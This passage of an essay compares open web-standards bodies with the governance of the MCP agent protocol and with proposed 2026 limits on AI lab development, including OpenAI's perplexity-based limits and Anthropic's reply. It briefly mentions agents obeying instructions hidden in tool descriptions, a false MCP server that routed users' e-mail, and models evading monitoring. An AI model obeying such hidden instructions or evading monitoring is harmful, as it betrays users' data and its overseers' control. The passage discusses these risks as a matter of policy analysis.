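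But MCP's maintainers do not have to do this, and contributors cannot replace leaders who decline. When Bucknall and colleagues wrote, the official registry of MCP servers had put off scanning servers' code until a later version. Under the specification, users were expected to understand and consent to everything an agent did with their data, which few people could do. Someone whose e-mail passed through the false Postmark server may never have heard of MCP. Idit Levine, whose company Solo.io makes software for connecting agents, told the Amsterdam audience that she lost sleep over agents she did not run, such as one a teenager sets loose on sensitive systems. Her company's safeguards do not protect against such agents.

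The critics' argument also has weak points. Bucknall and colleagues argue that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP are present, but they do not claim to have shown that one already exists. They also acknowledge that nobody yet has a robust remedy for some of the worst problems, such as an agent that obeys instructions hidden in a tool's description. A formal committee could not have written a remedy into the standard either. A wider membership also does not guarantee a better result. The W3C's Do Not Track group included privacy researchers, browser makers and advertisers, and they could not agree on what "tracking" meant.

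Political scientists distinguish between rules that serve people's interests and rules that people had a say in making. Bucknall and colleagues borrow this distinction and add a third test, whether the process is open and its leaders accountable. Arguments based on speed and working code concern only results. They don't justify letting two maintainers decide, and that justification matters more as agents handle more of other people's affairs. Good results may be enough to justify a message format, since everyone can see whether it works. But people harmed by a bad security default often find out years later, when it is much harder to change.

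### Proposals to limit AI systems in 2026

AI developers have also begun to discuss rules for themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI labs adopt common limits based partly on a measure called perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) describes perplexity as a gauge of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Loss, a related measure, is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two rise and fall together.

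On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Labs would promise not to pass a given limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI did not say what the first limit would be or how a lab would show that it had met the conditions for passing it. In a short commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

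Anthropic replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and argued that loss was a poor basis for a limit because it describes only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text. It doesn't cover the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the examples he gave, with scores from Anthropic's index of general ability.

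| OpenAI model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a lab could change its training to make the loss look worse while keeping the model just as capable. He also feared that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from people's intentions. He suggested also tracking the finished model's abilities, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

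This exchange resembles the early WHATWG in that competitors published data, argued openly about a technical definition and did not wait for a formal body. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki admitted that the figures would give rivals a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared measures was more urgent. Hickson's 2009 codec message served a similar purpose by laying out each company's position so that everyone could see where they disagreed.

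The incentives are quite different. Browser makers gained from a shared format because pages then worked in all their products. A lab that observes a limit gives something up. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports OpenAI's own argument that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. Invented payoffs for one of two labs show the problem:

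| The lab's choice | Its rival observes the limit | Its rival breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the limit | 5 | 0 |
| Break the limit | 8 | 2 |

The lab does better by breaking the limit whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both observed it. In the earlier coordination game, by contrast, a browser maker had no reason to drop a format that authors were using. But suppose the lab worries enough about unsafe AI that breaking the limit alone is worth only 4 to it. It will observe the limit if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will too. OpenAI's call for shared rules makes most sense if the labs are this worried, and even then each has to know what the others are doing.

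Browser makers could download a rival's browser to check it, but an AI lab cannot download a rival's unreleased model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic when it studied how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, and it said where they rested on secret information. But *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, but the cuts mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, whereas a web developer could have rerun a browser test.

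An agreement to hold back products also raises harder questions under competition law than an agreement on a file format. WHATWG's members needed an antitrust clause even to cooperate on HTML. Labs would probably want a government's approval before jointly delaying better models.

The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the White House accord of September 2026 as a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump. No government signed WHATWG's agreement. The closest web example of government involvement is the British competition authority's supervision of Google's Privacy Sandbox, but Google's commitments were legally binding.
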